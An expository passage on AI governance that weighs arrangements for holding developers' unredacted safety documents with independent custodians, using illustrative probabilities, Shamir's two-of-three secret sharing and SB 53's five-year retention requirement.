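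Giving copies to more custodians makes a warning harder to suppress but the information easier to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year each custodian has a 5% chance of having its copy stolen and a 30% chance of staying silent when it should speak, and that one custodian's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the whole file | Chance that a warning stays buried |
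|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 30% |
| Three custodians with full copies | 14% | 3% |
| Three custodians with one part each, all needed | 0.01% | 66% |
| Three custodians, any two of whom can open the file | 0.7% | 22% |

The last arrangement is better than a single custodian on both counts, and it is technically possible. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into three pieces so that the secret can be rebuilt from any two, while one alone reveals nothing.

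But custodians can't notice a danger in a file they haven't opened, so this method suits records that people need only in a dispute. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their public documents for five years. If developers had to deposit a sealed copy on the day they published, they couldn't alter it later, and two custodians could open it if a court or an auditor questioned a redaction. Evaluators looking for current dangers need to read the files, so full copies in a few secure places are better for them.

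The three custodians would also have to be independent of each other. If one developer chose and paid all three, a single threat to stop paying could silence them all, and the chance of a suppressed warning would be much closer to 30% than to 3%, even though each held a full copy.
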